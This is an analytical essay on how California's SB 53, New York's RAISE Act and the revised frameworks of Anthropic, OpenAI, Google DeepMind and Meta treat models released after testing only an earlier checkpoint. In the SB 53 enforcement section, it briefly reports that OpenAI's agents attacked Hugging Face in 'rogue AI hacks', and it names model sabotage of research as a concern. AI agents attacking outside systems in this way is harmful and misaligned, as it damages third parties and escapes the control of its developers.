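A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The statute doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

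A company could decide whether a modification is substantial based on added computation, a gain on benchmarks, a new product name or a committee's judgment, and the companies that rewrote their frameworks in 2026 had to choose a basis. In California, a substantial modification directly requires only a new report, while the EU Code's rule on deliberate changes can require a new full assessment.

It is uncertain whether the company's own criterion determines if a model has been substantially modified. The California Legislature clearly expected companies to set one. But the duty to publish uses the phrase "substantially modified" without adding "as determined by the developer", and the law "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". A court could therefore find that a model had been substantially modified even if it did not meet the developer's criterion. That seems right for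 extreme cases, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty by setting a criterion that no update would meet. In ordinary cases, a court would probably defer to a reasonable criterion that the company had applied consistently.

SB 53 also doesn't specify which earlier version a developer should compare an update with. A company could compare it with the last version it reported on, so that small changes add up, as they did under Anthropic's 2024 rule for comprehensive assessments. But it could also compare each update only with the one before, in which case a long series of small updates might never require a report.

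It is also unclear whether adding new tools to a model counts as modifying it. The statute's definition of an AI model, "an engineered or machine-based system", is broad enough to include more than weights. But a model is a frontier model only if its training used more than a certain amount of computation, and adding web search to a product involves no training. A developer could avoid the question by explicitly covering tools in its criterion.

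No California agency has a general power to settle these questions by regulation. By 1 January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement does not cover the term "substantially modified".

### What the transparency report must contain

Every frontier developer's report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of:

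- its assessments of catastrophic risks from the model under its framework;
- the results;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- other steps it took to fulfil the framework's requirements for the model.

A system card that contains all this is enough. The statute doesn't require the report to identify which version produced each result, but it refers to risks "from the frontier model", which in a report on B most naturally means B. The hypothetical developer could answer that it assessed B's risks by testing A and allowing a safety margin. If its framework permits that method, a summary of A's results would probably satisfy the requirement.

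California's law encourages, but doesn't require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. A developer that followed the STREAM standard would exceed the law's requirements by naming the version it tested and estimating how much that version differed from the released one.

Developers may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. These duties apply only to information that would otherwise have been in the document, so a developer that never mentions A does not have to explain the omission. SB 53 also has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be replicated.

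### Could a hidden mismatch be a misleading statement?

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. It also prohibits a large developer from misleading people about its compliance with its framework. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

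No court or California official appears to have applied this rule to a version mismatch. The assessments below are an interpretation of the statute's wording.

| What the report on B might say | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "B scored 61% on our biology test." | False, because nobody ran the test on B |
| "Biology test: 61%, below our alarm level", with no version named | True of A, but probably misleading in a report on B |
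| "An earlier version scored 61%." | True, and a reader can tell that B may differ, though not by how much |
| "Checkpoint A scored 61%. We trained the model for five more weeks and did not repeat the test." | Neither false nor misleading |

The unlabelled score is the most realistic case and the hardest to judge. The attorney general could argue that anyone reading a report on B would take the 61% as B's score. The developer knew it wasn't and could have said so in a few words. The developer might reply that the law bans misleading statements but doesn't require complete ones, and that people in the industry know companies often test near-final checkpoints.

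Much would depend on the word "materially", which SB 53 doesn't define. In other areas of law, a fact is usually material if a reasonable person would consider it important. If B would also have scored about 60%, the missing label arguably changed nothing, but if B would have scored 72%, the mismatch led the developer to tell the public that a model above the alarm level was below it. The developer didn't know B's score when it published the report, which supports its claim of good faith. But it knew that it had no score for B, which makes it harder to show that the statement was reasonable.

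A false claim of compliance would be easier to prove. If a company promised in its framework to test the release version and then reported that it had followed the framework, the attorney general would only have to show which weights the testers had used.

### Penalties and enforcement in California

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement and failing to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so they have duties under the law but face no penalty from it.

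A million dollars is a small sum for these companies. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as "large", takes in almost $10 million a week. If delaying a release by three weeks to test B properly cost it only a tenth of its revenue for that period, it would lose almost $3 million, more than the maximum penalty for a single violation. The EU's maximum fine for the same company is at least €15 million. Reputational damage from a public lawsuit may deter companies more than the penalty.

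The attorney general would also have to find out about the mismatch. Members of the testing team would know, and SB 53 bars the developer from retaliating if they report it to the attorney general. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, provided they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

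The first public allegation of a violation came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the law and the company's own safety commitments by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". There appears to have been no public ruling since.

California's biggest case against an AI developer so far relies on older, general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September 2026, while investigating how its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that his department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Pho's *California’s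 first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that this was a mistake.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances about secure testing and monitoring while failing to follow its own policies. The lawsuit doesn't concern final weights, but a similar claim could apply to a company that presented one model version's test results as another's. SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under other laws.

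*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical report and independent report it had published.

California is still working out how to apply SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad. On version mismatches, the most useful step would be for the attorney general to state publicly whether an unlabelled score from an earlier checkpoint is misleading.

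### New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53, and its original text was closer to SB 1047. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer needed a written safety protocol that described in detail how it would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including after somebody modified the model or ran it with more computing power. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure, and could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk.

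Like SB 1047, this version of the Act did not mention final weights. But a developer that had tested only A would have had to justify releasing B under the ban on unreasonable risk, with records that an investigator could check. The original Act also prohibited developers from knowingly making materially misleading statements or omissions. The ban on omissions fits a hidden mismatch better than California's wording does, because an unlabelled 61% is misleading due to what the developer left out.

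Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment replaces the safety protocol with a framework and transparency report much like California's. It also removes both the ban on deploying a model with an unreasonable risk and the duty to keep replicable test records.

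| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, as passed in 2025 | RAISE, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Assess whether the model can cause critical harm | As the developer's framework provides | Follow a detailed written testing procedure | As the developer's framework provides |
| Test records that outsiders could replicate | Required | Not required | Required | Not required |
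| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amended Act still goes further than SB 53 by requiring a framework to describe in detail how the developer handles each subject. A sentence such as "we test models as appropriate before release" might be enough in California but would be hard to defend as detailed. The requirement applies to the description rather than the quality of the policy, so a developer could explain in detail that it tests a near-final checkpoint, expects little change afterwards and doesn't repeat the tests.

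New York is also creating an office for frontier AI, within its Department of Financial Services, that can make rules. This power could matter more than any other difference between the two states' laws. The office could try to require transparency reports to state which version of the model produced each score, or define when an update counts as a substantial modification. A developer might argue in court that such a rule goes beyond the Act. But a disclosure rule would fit a transparency law much better than a rule requiring tests of the final weights, which would bring back a kind of duty that the amendment removed.

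### Illinois and federal preemption

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) groups it with California's and New York's laws and describes all three as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Congress could preempt all of these laws, meaning override them with a federal law. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law" or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

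Federal attempts to preempt state AI laws began before SB 53 took effect. In 2025, Congress struck a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a bill. Later that year, 36 state attorneys general opposed adding a similar provision to the annual defence bill. The Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into whether it could preempt state AI laws itself. California Attorney General Bonta opposed the inquiry (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*).

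None of this appears to have displaced the state laws by late 2026, when California was still implementing SB 53. The White House Accord of September 2026 doesn't preempt them either, because its commitments are voluntary.

### Versions A, B and C under the state laws

This example assumes that the invented developer is a large frontier developer and that all three versions are above 10^26 operations. SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for A, because only the developer's staff and outside testers have used it. B is a new frontier model, so its report is due by day 42. The report must summarize the assessments the developer carried out under its framework, which are the tests on A and the refusal tests on B.

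California's attorney general could object if the developer published no report by day 42, if its framework had promised capability tests on B, or if the report claimed that B had scored 61%. The attorney general could also challenge a report that gave the 61% score without naming a version, but that challenge would be less certain to succeed.

SB 53 alone does not give the attorney general grounds to object that the capability tests used A, that the results were two weeks old at release, that five weeks of post-training went untested, or that a nine-point margin was too small for a model scoring 61%. The attorney general could raise these objections only if the developer had made a relevant promise in its own framework. Under the Code, the EU's AI Office could raise all of them by asking whether A's results were still appropriate evidence about B.

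If outside researchers then found that B scored 72%, SB 53 would not require the developer to test B again, withdraw it or correct the report, unless the developer's framework did. But the developer could no longer repeat in good faith that B was below the alarm level. The attorney general might argue that leaving the old figure on the developer's website was misleading, though the statute doesn't address whether a statement can become misleading after publication.

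The developer uses its own criterion to decide whether C counts as a substantial modification. If the criterion is a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute, C needs no new report because it has only 1.2 times as much as B. Users of C would then have to rely on B's report, whose only capability score came from A, about 130 days and two versions earlier. If the criterion is a three-point gain on the biology test, the developer has to run that test on C to find out whether C needs a new report.

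From January 2027, New York's amended Act would lead to much the same results, unless the new office's rules add requirements. The state could object that a framework was too vague about which versions the developer tests, even if the developer had followed it exactly. Once the developer had described its practice in enough detail, New York could hold it to that description, but the Act would still allow the developer to release B based on A's tests.

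## 2026: company frameworks rewritten under the new laws

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers for breaking their own published frameworks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all published new or revised frameworks during the year, and Meta has issued a second version of its framework. None of the four promises to run a full set of capability tests on the exact weights it releases. They differ mostly in what triggers a test or a report. The trigger is a schedule for Anthropic, a deployment for OpenAI, the end of a post-training run for Google DeepMind, and a release or a gain in ability for Meta.

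### Voluntary promises and legal ones

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two documents, one voluntary and one written to satisfy the law.

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures. Where the law requires more, or something different, the company uses separate documents, including the Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53.

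OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has a similar relationship to the company's Preparedness Framework. It is OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. OpenAI wrote that it would "continue to use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and it has kept using it. The company later classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, which is a label from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework uses numbered tiers instead.

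The split affects what California can enforce. SB 53 obliges a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under that law. If Anthropic broke a promise that it had made only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, or OpenAI one that it had made only in the Preparedness Framework, the attorney general would have no violation of the statutory framework to point to. (A false public statement about keeping the promise might still be unlawful.)

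OpenAI makes its more exact promise in its voluntary document, the Preparedness Framework. There it uses the term "deployment candidate model", the closest it has come to naming the final weights. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it refers only to "models in scope". OpenAI says it keeps both documents because the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science and may go beyond the law, so it uses its own definitions and no legal compute thresholds. Still, a company that wanted to limit its legal exposure would also divide its promises in much the same way.

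### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Until then, the policy required a comprehensive assessment of any new model that was notably more capable than the last one assessed. Version 3.0 has no such rule, and its main requirement is a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports each cover many models and "will not be published with each new model release".

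A Risk Report under version 3.0 had to cover every model available to the public on the day of publication. It also had to cover models used only inside the company if they could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. Any model that Anthropic was using for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically met this condition.

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. The most relevant change was the introduction of a "coverage date" in version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. A Risk Report now describes the company's models as they stood on that date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said it wants the reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay useful for several months, and that this is easier if staff don't have to add very recent changes at short notice.

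This is a sensible way to write a careful report, but it leaves gaps. If a report published on 31 January has a coverage date of 1 January, a model released on 2 January falls outside it. The next report can appear as late as 31 July, so the public could use the model for almost seven months before any Risk Report covered it. If Anthropic withdrew the model before the next coverage date, no Risk Report would have to cover it.

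Off-cycle updates fill part of the gap. Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual model in two situations:

- It releases a model that it judges to be significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all the models it has analysed in public. The analysis is then due within 30 days.

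Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to compare a new model only with those in the latest Risk Report. Version 3.4 adds models that Anthropic has analysed in a system card or another public document. A model joins the comparison only once Anthropic has published an analysis of its risks, so the comparison can still capture small gains that add up over several updates. If three successive updates are each slightly better than the last and none gets a published analysis, Anthropic has to compare the third with the model that preceded all three.

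Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the coverage-date rule. Its misalignment chapter runs to more than 60 pages, of which about one covers models other than Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which appears to be unreleased. The policy allows Anthropic to analyse similar models together, as it expects to do, but requires it to justify the grouping. The report describes Anthropic's models as of 15 July, the date that METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also uses. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, almost four months after that date.

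### Whether a periodic report replaces a test before release

Versions 3.0 and 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy do not require the company to finish any capability test before it releases a model. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions "based on our risk assessments", but the policy sets no limit on how old those assessments can be or how much the model may have changed since then.

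The off-cycle rule doesn't restore the test. Anthropic has to decide whether a new model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, which in practice requires some measurements. But general benchmarks might be enough for that, and the published analysis can rely on results from an earlier checkpoint.

Anthropic doesn't regard this as a shortcoming. Even in the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, which are more ambitious than the company's own commitments, Anthropic notes that a developer might cover a broad category of models in one analysis, so that "there isn't a new analysis needed for each release".

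There is a reasonable case for the change. Some of the dangers Anthropic worries about most, such as a model sabotaging the company's own research, don't depend on a release, and a report every few months also covers internal models. In the report, Anthropic also has to assess the safeguards together with the model's abilities, which it can't do with a benchmark score.

The case is weaker for biological misuse, because much of that danger begins when the public gets access to the model, and a report that appears months later can't inform the decision to release it.

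Anthropic has continued to test new models since February and publishes the results in system cards, and SB 53 requires a transparency report for every new frontier model. But the promise to test before release is no longer in the company's best-known safety policy, so a reader has to look for it in the Frontier Compliance Framework or infer it from what Anthropic does.

Outside reviewers provide a partial check. A Risk Report must go through external review if it is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers must address whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, so they could object to a score that doesn't specify the model version. About once a year, another third party checks whether Anthropic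 followed the policy's main procedures, but this check is unlikely to catch a version mismatch because the policy has no procedure for versions.

### OpenAI's tests before deployment

OpenAI's clearest commitment in the Frontier Governance Framework is that models in scope "undergo a suite of scalable evaluations" before deployment. This closely follows the Preparedness Framework's commitment to automated tests, but it now has legal force in California. OpenAI would be violating its statutory framework if it released a covered model without running the suite.

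The weak point is that OpenAI doesn't define "model" in the framework or specify which checkpoint should go through the suite. A developer could therefore argue that A and B are one model, already tested as A. That argument is stronger here than under the Preparedness Framework, where the words "deployment candidate" count against it.

OpenAI also treats a single round of testing as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may be able to do. It applies safety margins but doesn't say how large they are. It has treated models as having reached a new threshold when it couldn't rule that out, which makes the choice of version less important. If the invented developer did this with version B, B would get the stronger safeguards whether it would score 60% or 72%. The developer wouldn't need to know the exact score unless B might be approaching the next threshold. The stronger safeguards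 block some legitimate biology questions, but this precaution doesn't delay the release.

### OpenAI's wording beside the EU Code

For changes after release, OpenAI borrows much of its language from the EU Code but weakens several of the verbs.

| Subject | What the EU Code requires | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Light tests | Run them at suitable trigger points throughout the lifecycle, and justify the choice of trigger points | "may from time to time conduct lighter-touch model evaluations" |
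| Release of an updated model | A possible trigger point, if the company chooses it | One of the trigger points that "may" apply |
| A deliberate change that undermines the case for safety | Finish a full assessment and update the report before releasing the change | Update the report "as appropriate" after an assessment, with no deadline |
| Six-monthly update for the most capable models | Provide one, with some exceptions | "determine whether to update" |
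| Exception for an unchanged model | The model hasn't changed | Its capabilities "have not materially changed" |

The difference in the first row matters most. OpenAI's wording would let it release an updated model without running any light tests. It would then have to update its report only if it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the risks were no longer acceptable, and it might not have such grounds without a test.

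This doesn't show that OpenAI is breaking the Code, because the document is only the public summary of its EU framework and the full version may contain firmer commitments. OpenAI also signed the Code, so the AI Office will judge it by the Code's wording, whatever the framework says. In California, however, there is no fuller version. This is the framework the attorney general can enforce, and where it says OpenAI "may" do something, OpenAI doesn't violate it by not doing it.

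The Frontier Governance Framework also does not describe how OpenAI decides that a model is "substantially modified", although SB 53 requires it to. The closest passage is a rule for updating a model report when the case for safety no longer holds, for example after further post-training or new integrations. But OpenAI limits that rule to models "subject to the EU AI Act", and it concerns updates to an existing report.

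OpenAI could reply that nearly all its frontier models are on sale in the EU, and that it treats the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document, so one rule covers both. This defence is plausible, but the statute requires the company to describe its method, and readers shouldn't have to infer it from a rule about another jurisdiction. If a court accepted the defence, OpenAI's threshold for a substantial modification would be high, because a model could improve noticeably without "materially" undermining the reasons for thinking it safe.

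### Google DeepMind's comparison after post-training

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the most specific of the four about checkpoints. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, sets out two kinds of assessment.

The fuller one is the critical capability assessment. It includes what the company calls early warning evaluations, which are tests aimed at particular threats. The assessment is due "prior to the first external deployment" of a new frontier model. The company can skip it for a small, private release, such as a release to a few trusted testers, if the appropriate internal body accepts the risk.

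The lighter one is the material capability change assessment. Google DeepMind conducts it "on various checkpoints upon the completion of a post-training run" to see whether a version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better. The assessment draws on general benchmarks and on facts such as the model's size and origin. If the version has improved, the company asks whether the gain "could materially undermine the justification" for considering the model's risks acceptable, and it "may also" run light versions of the early warning evaluations to find out. If the gain could do so, the new version needs another critical capability assessment.

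The comparison is always with the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment, so small gains add up, as they did under Anthropic's 2024 policy. SB 53 doesn't require this.

Google DeepMind also uses "substantial modification", which is close to the statute's wording. It appears to use the same two questions, about increased ability and weakened justification, to decide both whether a modification is substantial and whether it needs a further assessment. Its framework has no separate criterion for publishing a new report.

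The company runs general benchmarks first, and the tests of dangerous abilities are optional. This order is a weakness because a post-training run could make a model better at virology without changing its scores in mathematics or coding, and the company would then have no obvious reason to look further.

In its glossary, Google DeepMind treats all checkpoints and versions as one model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. It adds that by "model" it "may be referring to a checkpoint or version". The critical capability assessment before a first release can therefore use a checkpoint from weeks earlier. The EU guidelines also treat such versions as one model, but they don't pair that definition with a check after post-training, as the framework does.

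Google DeepMind's framework replaces the sixfold compute interval from 2024 with alert thresholds. The company sets these slightly below its capability thresholds so that a model will trigger an alert before it can reach a capability threshold between assessments. Google DeepMind can lower the alert thresholds, or test more often, if progress is so fast that the "safety buffer is no longer adequate", but the framework gives no figure for that buffer.

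Google DeepMind says in its framework's section on disclosure that it "aims" to inform the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The company does not promise in that section to tell the public which version it tested.

### Meta's triggers for tests and reports

Meta has moved further from a fixed schedule than Google DeepMind. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* states that the company doesn't have "a fixed set of evaluations" for every frontier model. Meta compares each model during development with a group of similar models and runs further tests if it sees abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, it would typically assess cybersecurity risks once a model could code to a certain standard.

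Meta's assessments "typically use a version of the Frontier AI before safety mitigations", which is close to a helpful-only version. Meta then assigns a risk level, adds safeguards and assesses the remaining risk before deployment. The assessment of remaining risk can rely on "evaluations conducted throughout training", so Meta can use a result from an early checkpoint.

(Readers of the framework should be careful with the word "checkpoint". In the section on loss of control, Meta uses "capability checkpoint" for a simple test that a model must pass before harder ones begin, and the term has nothing to do with saved weights.)

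Some of Meta's tests would be easy to repeat on a late version of a model. In cybersecurity, a model first gets ten tries at each of a set of simple challenges. If it solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and won't go ahead with the planned deployment until the model has been through a harder set. Meta could rerun the simple set shortly before release and use the same threshold to decide whether the harder set is needed, but its framework doesn't require a rerun.

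Meta also gives an example of refusal rates it would accept, in which a model refuses or answers safely on at least 80% of a biological refusal test, and on at least 40% when testers use typical attacks. Refusal rates can differ greatly between two late variants, as SecureBio found with GPT-6.2 Astra, so these figures mean little unless Meta tests the variant it intends to release.

The framework has more detailed triggers for reports than for tests. Meta calls its model reports preparedness reports and publishes one for each frontier release, "as appropriate", in circumstances that include:

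- a new model that it has pretrained from scratch;
- a significant update that used substantially more computation than the last version with a report, or that crossed a risk threshold;
- significant changes that materially increase a model's abilities in the risk areas, including new tools, workflows or types of input.

The third item counts new tools as a reason for a report even if the weights are the same, while SB 53 leaves open whether they are. The second item gives no number for "substantial", so it might mean 20% more computation or twice as much.

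Meta is also the only one of the four to address the common practice of giving a new version to a small share of users and comparing the results with those of the old one. Before such a trial, Meta promises a preliminary assessment if the new version is "reasonably likely to be more capable than prior controlled deployments or releases" in the areas of catastrophic risk. As with OpenAI's rules, the duty depends on a prediction, but the assessment would at least examine something close to the version that users get.

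Meta's promise on disclosure comes closest to covering a mismatch between the tested and released versions of a model. Meta promises to disclose in its preparedness reports known problems that might make its test results a poor guide to the risks in real use. If Meta tested one version and released another after five more weeks of training, it would know about such a problem. Meta's own example is training that makes a model's reasoning harder to interpret, so the company might read the promise more narrowly, but its ordinary meaning covers a mismatch.

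### The four frameworks compared

| Framework | Version that the rule names | When tests run | What triggers a new test | Disclosure of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Models in public use on the coverage date, and some internal ones | No time fixed in relation to release; results appear every three to six months | None stated; a significantly more capable model needs a published analysis | Evaluations for each covered model, with no duty to name the checkpoint |
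| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "Models in scope" | Before deployment | Grounds to think that the risks are no longer acceptable; light tests of updates are optional | No specific promise |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | A "model", which can mean any checkpoint or version | Before the first external deployment, with a lighter check after post-training runs | A material gain since the last fully assessed checkpoint that could undermine the case for safety | No specific promise |
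| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Typically a version without safety mitigations | During development and before deployment | Relevant abilities appearing in development, or a trial of a version likely to be more capable | Known issues that limit how well the tests apply to real use |

OpenAI makes the firmest promise to test something before every covered deployment, and Google DeepMind has the best rule for detecting changes in a later version. A company could combine the two by running the automated suite on the version it is about to release and comparing the scores with those of the last fully assessed checkpoint. The hypothetical developer could do both between day 35 and day 42.

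### Criticism of the rewritten commitments

Most of the published criticism concerns Anthropic, whose change was the largest. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. He also calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle, which fairly describes its rules on testing.

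GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, assesses the update more favourably. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports for making Anthropic more transparent, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. It worries that other developers will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

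Anthropic's record under its first policy supports both views. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. More seriously, it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy called for, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. This supports GovAI's point, because the number in the policy was more exact than the company's practice. But Anthropic could identify these failures only because the policy contained a deadline and a number. Version 3.4 sets no date for tests, so a similar delay would not breach it.

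Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It had previously committed to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. In version 3.0 it argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This is a serious argument against pausing development, which can delay a company by months, but it gives much less support to dropping a fixed test before release. Automated tests on a new version take days, and a company could promise to run them and publish the results without promising to stop if the results were bad.

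It is too early to tell whether GovAI's worry about other companies was justified. Google DeepMind's framework came out less than two months after Anthropic's, and its check after post-training addresses the tested version more directly than the company's 2024 compute interval did. OpenAI's weaker verbs support the worry, but they appear in a document the company wrote to comply with the law, and it still uses the Preparedness Framework alongside that document.

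Anthropic plans to introduce by 15 January 2027 a further policy on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company thinks rules meant to stop the deployment of dangerous models may need an addition covering the speed of research.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes the vice president praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's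 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The companies agreed in the Accord to hire external auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The Accord covers how companies supervise themselves and doesn't appear to address which version of a model they must test, so its effect on version mismatches will depend on what the auditors check.

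An audit of whether a company follows its own framework will be only as strict as the framework. At OpenAI, an auditor could confirm that the evaluation suite ran before deployment and could reasonably ask which weights it ran on. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an auditor could confirm that a Risk Report came out within six months, but that wouldn't show whether anyone had tested the latest release.

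The control standards could also require testers to record a digital fingerprint of the weights with every result. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the weights file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. An auditor could then compare the recorded fingerprint with that of the released version in minutes, and the company wouldn't have to show anyone the weights or delay a release. The comparison would reveal that two versions differ, but not whether the difference matters.

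In an opinion piece in *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors and calls this a giant loophole in the deal. The question is a good one, but her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter rules about who can do the work.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, might be more useful for this purpose than auditors who visit occasionally. They could see that post-training had continued after the tests and ask for the tests to be repeated before release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that his company has begun working with embedded evaluators and that the Accord advocated similar steps across the industry. He also wants legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, which would go further than the Accord by making such duties compulsory.

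### Versions B and C under two of the frameworks

Google DeepMind's framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy differ most in how they would treat the hypothetical release. In both cases, the developer has tested checkpoint A, which scored 61%, and plans to release version B on day 42 and version C around day 130. The 70% alarm level corresponds to one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds.

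Under Google DeepMind's rules, the tests on A can serve as the critical capability assessment because A and B come from the same foundational training run. When the post-training that produced B ends on day 35, the developer compares B with A. If B is much better at coding and somewhat better at scientific reasoning, the developer must consider whether a gain of that size could undermine its reasons for thinking B safe. Such a gain plainly could, because A was only nine points below the alarm level.

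If the developer runs its automated biology test to answer the question and B scores 72%, the developer has to carry out a new critical capability assessment before release, which would take until about day 63. But the biology test is optional, so the developer could decide from the general benchmarks alone that the gains had nothing to do with biology and release B on day 42.

The developer again compares C with A, unless B has had its own critical capability assessment. Suppose A would score 61%, B 64% and C 68%. C is only two points below the alarm level, which is much easier to see from its seven-point gain over A than from its four-point gain over B.

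Under Anthropic's policy, the developer only has to decide on day 42 whether B is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. If B is, the developer must publish an analysis, which can rely on A's 61%. If it isn't, the developer doesn't have to publish anything under the policy until the next Risk Report. In either case, it can release B without testing B's capabilities.

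Suppose the next Risk Report has a coverage date of day 120 and appears on day 150. It must document evaluations for B, so this is the first time the policy clearly requires results on the version people are using. A score of 72% might therefore become known up to 108 days after B's release.

C comes ten days too late for that report. Unless the developer judges C significantly more capable than B, the policy requires no analysis of C until the following report, which could appear as late as day 333. By then the public would have been using C for about 200 days.

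## 2025 to 2026: what published model reports say was tested

A model report is usually the only public source on which version of a model the developer tested. Recent reports differ in how they identify that version. In Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and xAI's on Grok 4.20, the final version is the default. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, has no such default for its capability tests. OpenAI identifies the version in some places, mostly where a test used an unusual one, and elsewhere calls the model "Astra".

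OpenAI may have run every important test on the released weights, so that omission doesn't show a mismatch. But it disclosed more in December 2024, when it said o1's Preparedness tests had used a near-final checkpoint.

| Model | Version in the developer's capability tests | Any test on the final weights? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | An ordinary version and, for some biology tests, a helpful-only one | Not stated |
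| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Final snapshots, unless otherwise specified | Yes |
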